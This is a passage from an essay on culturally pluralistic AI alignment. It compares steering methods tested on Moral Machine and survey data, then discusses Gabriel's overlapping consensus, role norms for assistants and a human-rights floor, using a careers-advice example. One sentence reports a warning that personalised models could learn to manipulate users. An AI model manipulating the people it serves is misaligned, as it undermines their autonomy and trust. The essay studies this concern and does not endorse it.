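The weighting also discounts firm convictions that conflict with the general model. If nearly everyone in a country thinks a daughter must not leave an ailing father, and the general model strongly favours leaving, the method will treat their answers as the least reliable. It gives far more weight to answers on questions where the general model rates the options almost equally, and where a difference between countries may be due to custom or chance.

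Oh and colleagues also compared the models' scores with the opinion surveys in GlobalOpinionQA. On a scale where 100 is a perfect match, the average for four countries rose from 83.0 to 89.7. Chile, Mexico and Canada improved by about 9 points each, while Australia fell slightly. The method had already done best on PRISM in these four countries, so the result probably overstates what it would achieve elsewhere.

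### Steering without training for each country

Collecting comparisons in every country takes time and money. Dao-Sy and colleagues therefore leave the language model unchanged and use the World Values Survey to write four descriptions for each country: a young person, a middle-aged person, an older person and the country as a whole. They give the model each dilemma under each description. Their method averages how strongly the model favours each answer and makes a small adjustment, which it mostly discards if two separate runs disagree. It then blends the result with a running average of its earlier decisions for that country.

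They tested this on Moral Machine dilemmas with seven language models and 20 countries. The distance between a model's choices and a country's average human choices fell by 10% to 24% for six of the models and by 3% for the smallest. In a separate comparison on one of the models, a single prompt describing the country's values made almost no difference.

Much of the improvement seems to depend little on the particular country. When the researchers supplied the wrong country's profile, the distance grew by at most 0.003 on one model, whose total improvement was more than 0.06, and by about 0.02 on a larger model. Dao-Sy and colleagues acknowledge that their measure rewards less extreme decisions. If a model saves the larger group 99% of the time and people in most countries do so about 75% of the time, moving the model to 80% brings it closer to nearly all of them.

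The running average is another reason for caution. By the last of a country's 310 dilemmas, it supplied 93% of each decision, and it combined dilemmas about age, gender, pets and everything else. This can bring a model closer to a country's averages, but it would be a bad way to advise one person. A careers assistant that worked like this would base its answer to the woman mostly on what earlier clients had asked.

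In the two most detailed tests, at least one of the four descriptions lost out on just over half of the dilemmas, by the method's internal measure. The researchers say that strong disagreement among the descriptions could be a reason to pass a decision to a person. That would catch disagreement between generations, but if people of every age in a country found the same choice hard, the descriptions might not disagree at all.

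### Who counts as a culture

Both methods treat a country as a culture. Yao and colleagues recruited participants more carefully, considering nationality, ethnicity, residence, language, family background and how people identified themselves. They also divided each culture into groups, by region in China and by ethnicity in Singapore. In their earlier figures, average values differed almost as much between groups within a culture as between cultures.

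Yao and colleagues compared how people ranked values in concrete situations and found that the rankings differed more between topics within one culture than between cultures on the same topic. The assistant may therefore learn more from knowing that the woman's question is about family than from knowing which country she comes from.

Smaller groups would hide fewer minorities, but each would soon contain too few people. Dividing a country into three age groups, four regions and five ethnic groups gives 60 combinations. Yao and colleagues had 150 participants from each culture they studied, which would average 2.5 people per combination. If the company does not divide the country, its reward model pools the minority with the majority, as the global model did.

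Language models cannot reliably fill the gaps by simulating members of a culture. In the same research, simulated answers were closer to those of people aged 18 to 44 than to those of older people. In Singapore, they matched the Chinese, Malay and Indian communities better than smaller groups such as Eurasians. They also tended to be closer to what participants thought their community expected than to what participants wanted themselves. A simulated Singaporean might therefore tell the woman what people think her community expects, which she probably knows already.

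Many countries have little data of any kind. Kotalawala and Jayatilleke (2026), in *PlurVA-LLM-2026 Shared Task Track-1*, trained one model to answer questions about values in China (790 labelled questions), Indonesia (366) and Sri Lanka (203). To make up for the shortage in Sri Lanka, they added 85 adapted school-exam questions, mostly about civics. Accuracy there rose from 87.3% to 89.0%, but a model can answer civics questions correctly without sharing a community's values. The Sri Lankan questions were all in Sinhala, although most of the country's Tamils and many of its Muslims speak Tamil.

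Their Indonesian results do show that keeping disagreement in the training data can help. Five people answered each question, and training on all five answers gave an accuracy of 68.9%, compared with 65.1% for training on the majority answer alone. For 72 of the 366 questions, two answers tied for first place, so a single label would have dropped one of them.

The company could avoid choosing cultural groups by learning each client's preferences, as Gârbacea recommends. She reports that personalised models did 15% to 30% better than others on a benchmark of personalised language tasks. She also warns that such models could trap people in their existing views or learn to manipulate them. Yao and colleagues object that individual preferences are not enough for social situations, because what counts as appropriate also depends on what other people expect. The woman may not care what her neighbours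 think, but her father has to live among them if she leaves.

### Hard choices within a culture and decisions for everyone

Some choices within a culture would remain hard even with a perfect model of that culture. For example, a culture that accepts any weight on family from 0.4 to 0.6 does not rank staying against taking the job. Steering replaces a single ranking for the world with one for each culture, so it needs to be combined with methods that leave some options unranked.

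Other decisions cannot be split by culture. If the woman's brother uses the same assistant with a different outlook, it may advise her to go and advise him to insist that she stay, but the family can have only one arrangement for the father's care. A hospital has one waiting list for livers, and a self-driving car cannot follow the values of both its passenger and every pedestrian it might hit.

Gabriel (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, gives three reasons why it is not enough for each society to choose its own principles. Some societies support oppressive practices, and a system that follows local opinion would help carry them out. Societies with decent but different principles can still come into conflict. And a technology may be hard to divide by territory, as the internet has been, because its basic design affects everyone who uses it.

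### Principles that people can accept for different reasons

Gabriel thinks the main task is to find principles that people regard as fair despite their different values. He does not think developers should look for the true moral theory and program it into machines. Even someone who had found that theory could not expect to convince everyone by argument, so building it into a powerful system would mean imposing it on those who disagreed.

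One of his suggestions is to look for what the philosopher John Rawls called an overlapping consensus, in which people accept the same principle for different reasons. The careers assistant might follow a rule never to urge a client to leave a dependent relative without care. A Confucian could accept this rule because of what children owe their parents, a utilitarian because neglect causes suffering, and a liberal because the father has rights of his own. They would not have to agree on whether the woman should go.

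Rawls also asked what principles people would choose behind a "veil of ignorance", without knowing their own moral beliefs or their place in society. Gabriel expects they would want AI to be safe and under some human control, and might want it to benefit the worst-off most. In the father's case, someone who did not know whether she would be the daughter or the father might choose a rule that lets the daughter decide after hearing what her absence would mean for him. People who believe that families should decide together could object that this rule favours individual choice. They could say the same of the thought experiment, since it asks each person to choose alone.

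A third possibility is to settle principles by discussion and voting, which can give them a legitimacy that a philosopher's argument cannot. But somebody has to decide whether individuals or states vote and how to count the votes, and the problems with voting rules then return. Gabriel recognises this danger but still thinks that people could use public debate to compare the proposals and build support for the better ones.

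### Norms for the role of an assistant

Tan and colleagues propose something narrower. They want people to agree on norms for the job a system does, without trying to settle their other disagreements. For a translation program, the norms might be accuracy and clarity. In their view, a good general assistant admits that it is unsure what the user values and does not pretend to know which option is better when a choice is hard. It also lets the user's values change without manipulating them, and it considers other people's interests.

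A practical advantage of this approach is that people who disagree about the duties of daughters may still agree that an adviser should explain the options honestly and not push a client towards the one that pays the adviser most. They already hold doctors and lawyers to standards that do not depend on a shared religion.

Wang objects that norms can be incommensurable too. Suppose the woman decides to go and asks the assistant to help her write to her father. She wants the letter to call the job temporary, although it is permanent, because she thinks the truth would make his last months miserable. The assistant should help its user and respect her judgement, but it should also not deceive other people. It can know that both norms apply without knowing which response is better. A slightly stronger reason on one side, such as a doctor's advice to spare him bad news, might not settle the matter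 either.

As the objection says, role norms do not remove hard choices, but a fair procedure can settle a choice without claiming to find the best option. If two sisters both want their grandmother's ring and neither has a better claim, they can toss a coin. The loser can accept the result with no reason to think that her sister deserved the ring more. Similarly, the company could ask people from the affected communities to choose a rule for letters like this one, and publish it. The rule might let the assistant help with a gentle letter but not write false statements. The company could then defend the rule by explaining how people chose it, without claiming that honesty outweighs kindness in general.

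Wang could reply that the choice of procedure may also be hard. Gabriel wants the procedure to be fair, to give detailed guidance, to stay acceptable over time, to leave few gaps and to include everyone willing to cooperate. A large assembly might include more people, while a small panel might produce more detailed rules, and neither may be better overall. This difficulty is limited, because people only have to find one procedure acceptable, not rank it above every alternative. It becomes serious if the same community keeps losing, because its members may then stop accepting the procedure, however fair it looked at the start.

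### Whether there is a shared floor

The sisters' coin toss is fair only because it would be acceptable for either of them to have the ring. A coin toss over whether to abandon the father would not be fair, so a procedure needs limits on the options it can choose from, and those limits would have to hold across cultures.

Human rights are the most developed candidate for a shared floor. Gabriel notes that writers have defended them from African, Islamic, Western and Confucian traditions, and that international law recognises rights to food, shelter, health care and education as well as protection from violence. In the terms used for Sen's partial comparisons, the floor would consist of rankings that hold under every admissible weighting. For example, a culture that gives family a high weight and one that gives it a low weight could both rank going after arranging care for the father above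 going without arranging it.

The floor has to be low for people to agree on it. Rights against violence have broad support and would stop the assistant from helping relatives lock the woman in the house, but they do not settle whether she should take the job. The father's right to health care seems more relevant. But rights to goods and services, such as health care, have less support around the world, and human rights mainly govern how states treat individuals, so it is unclear whether this right requires anything of his daughter or of a company's software.

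Agreement on general words is weak evidence of agreement on what to do. Jobin and colleagues examined 84 sets of ethical guidelines for AI in 2019 and found that they were converging on transparency, fairness, avoiding harm, responsibility and privacy. But the guidelines differed on what these principles meant and how to apply them. Some people think fairness requires only an unbiased procedure, for example, while others think it also concerns who benefits. Companies wrote the largest share of the guidelines, and Africa, Central Asia, and South and Central America had little representation.

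The case for a few basic protections is much stronger than the case for a detailed code. Even these protections should be open to revision, since Gabriel points out that people in the past widely accepted serious injustices and that people today may be making similar mistakes. The protections can also conflict. The father may want to keep his diagnosis private, while his daughter needs to know it before she decides about the job. A list that protects both his privacy and her freedom to plan her life does not rank one above the other.
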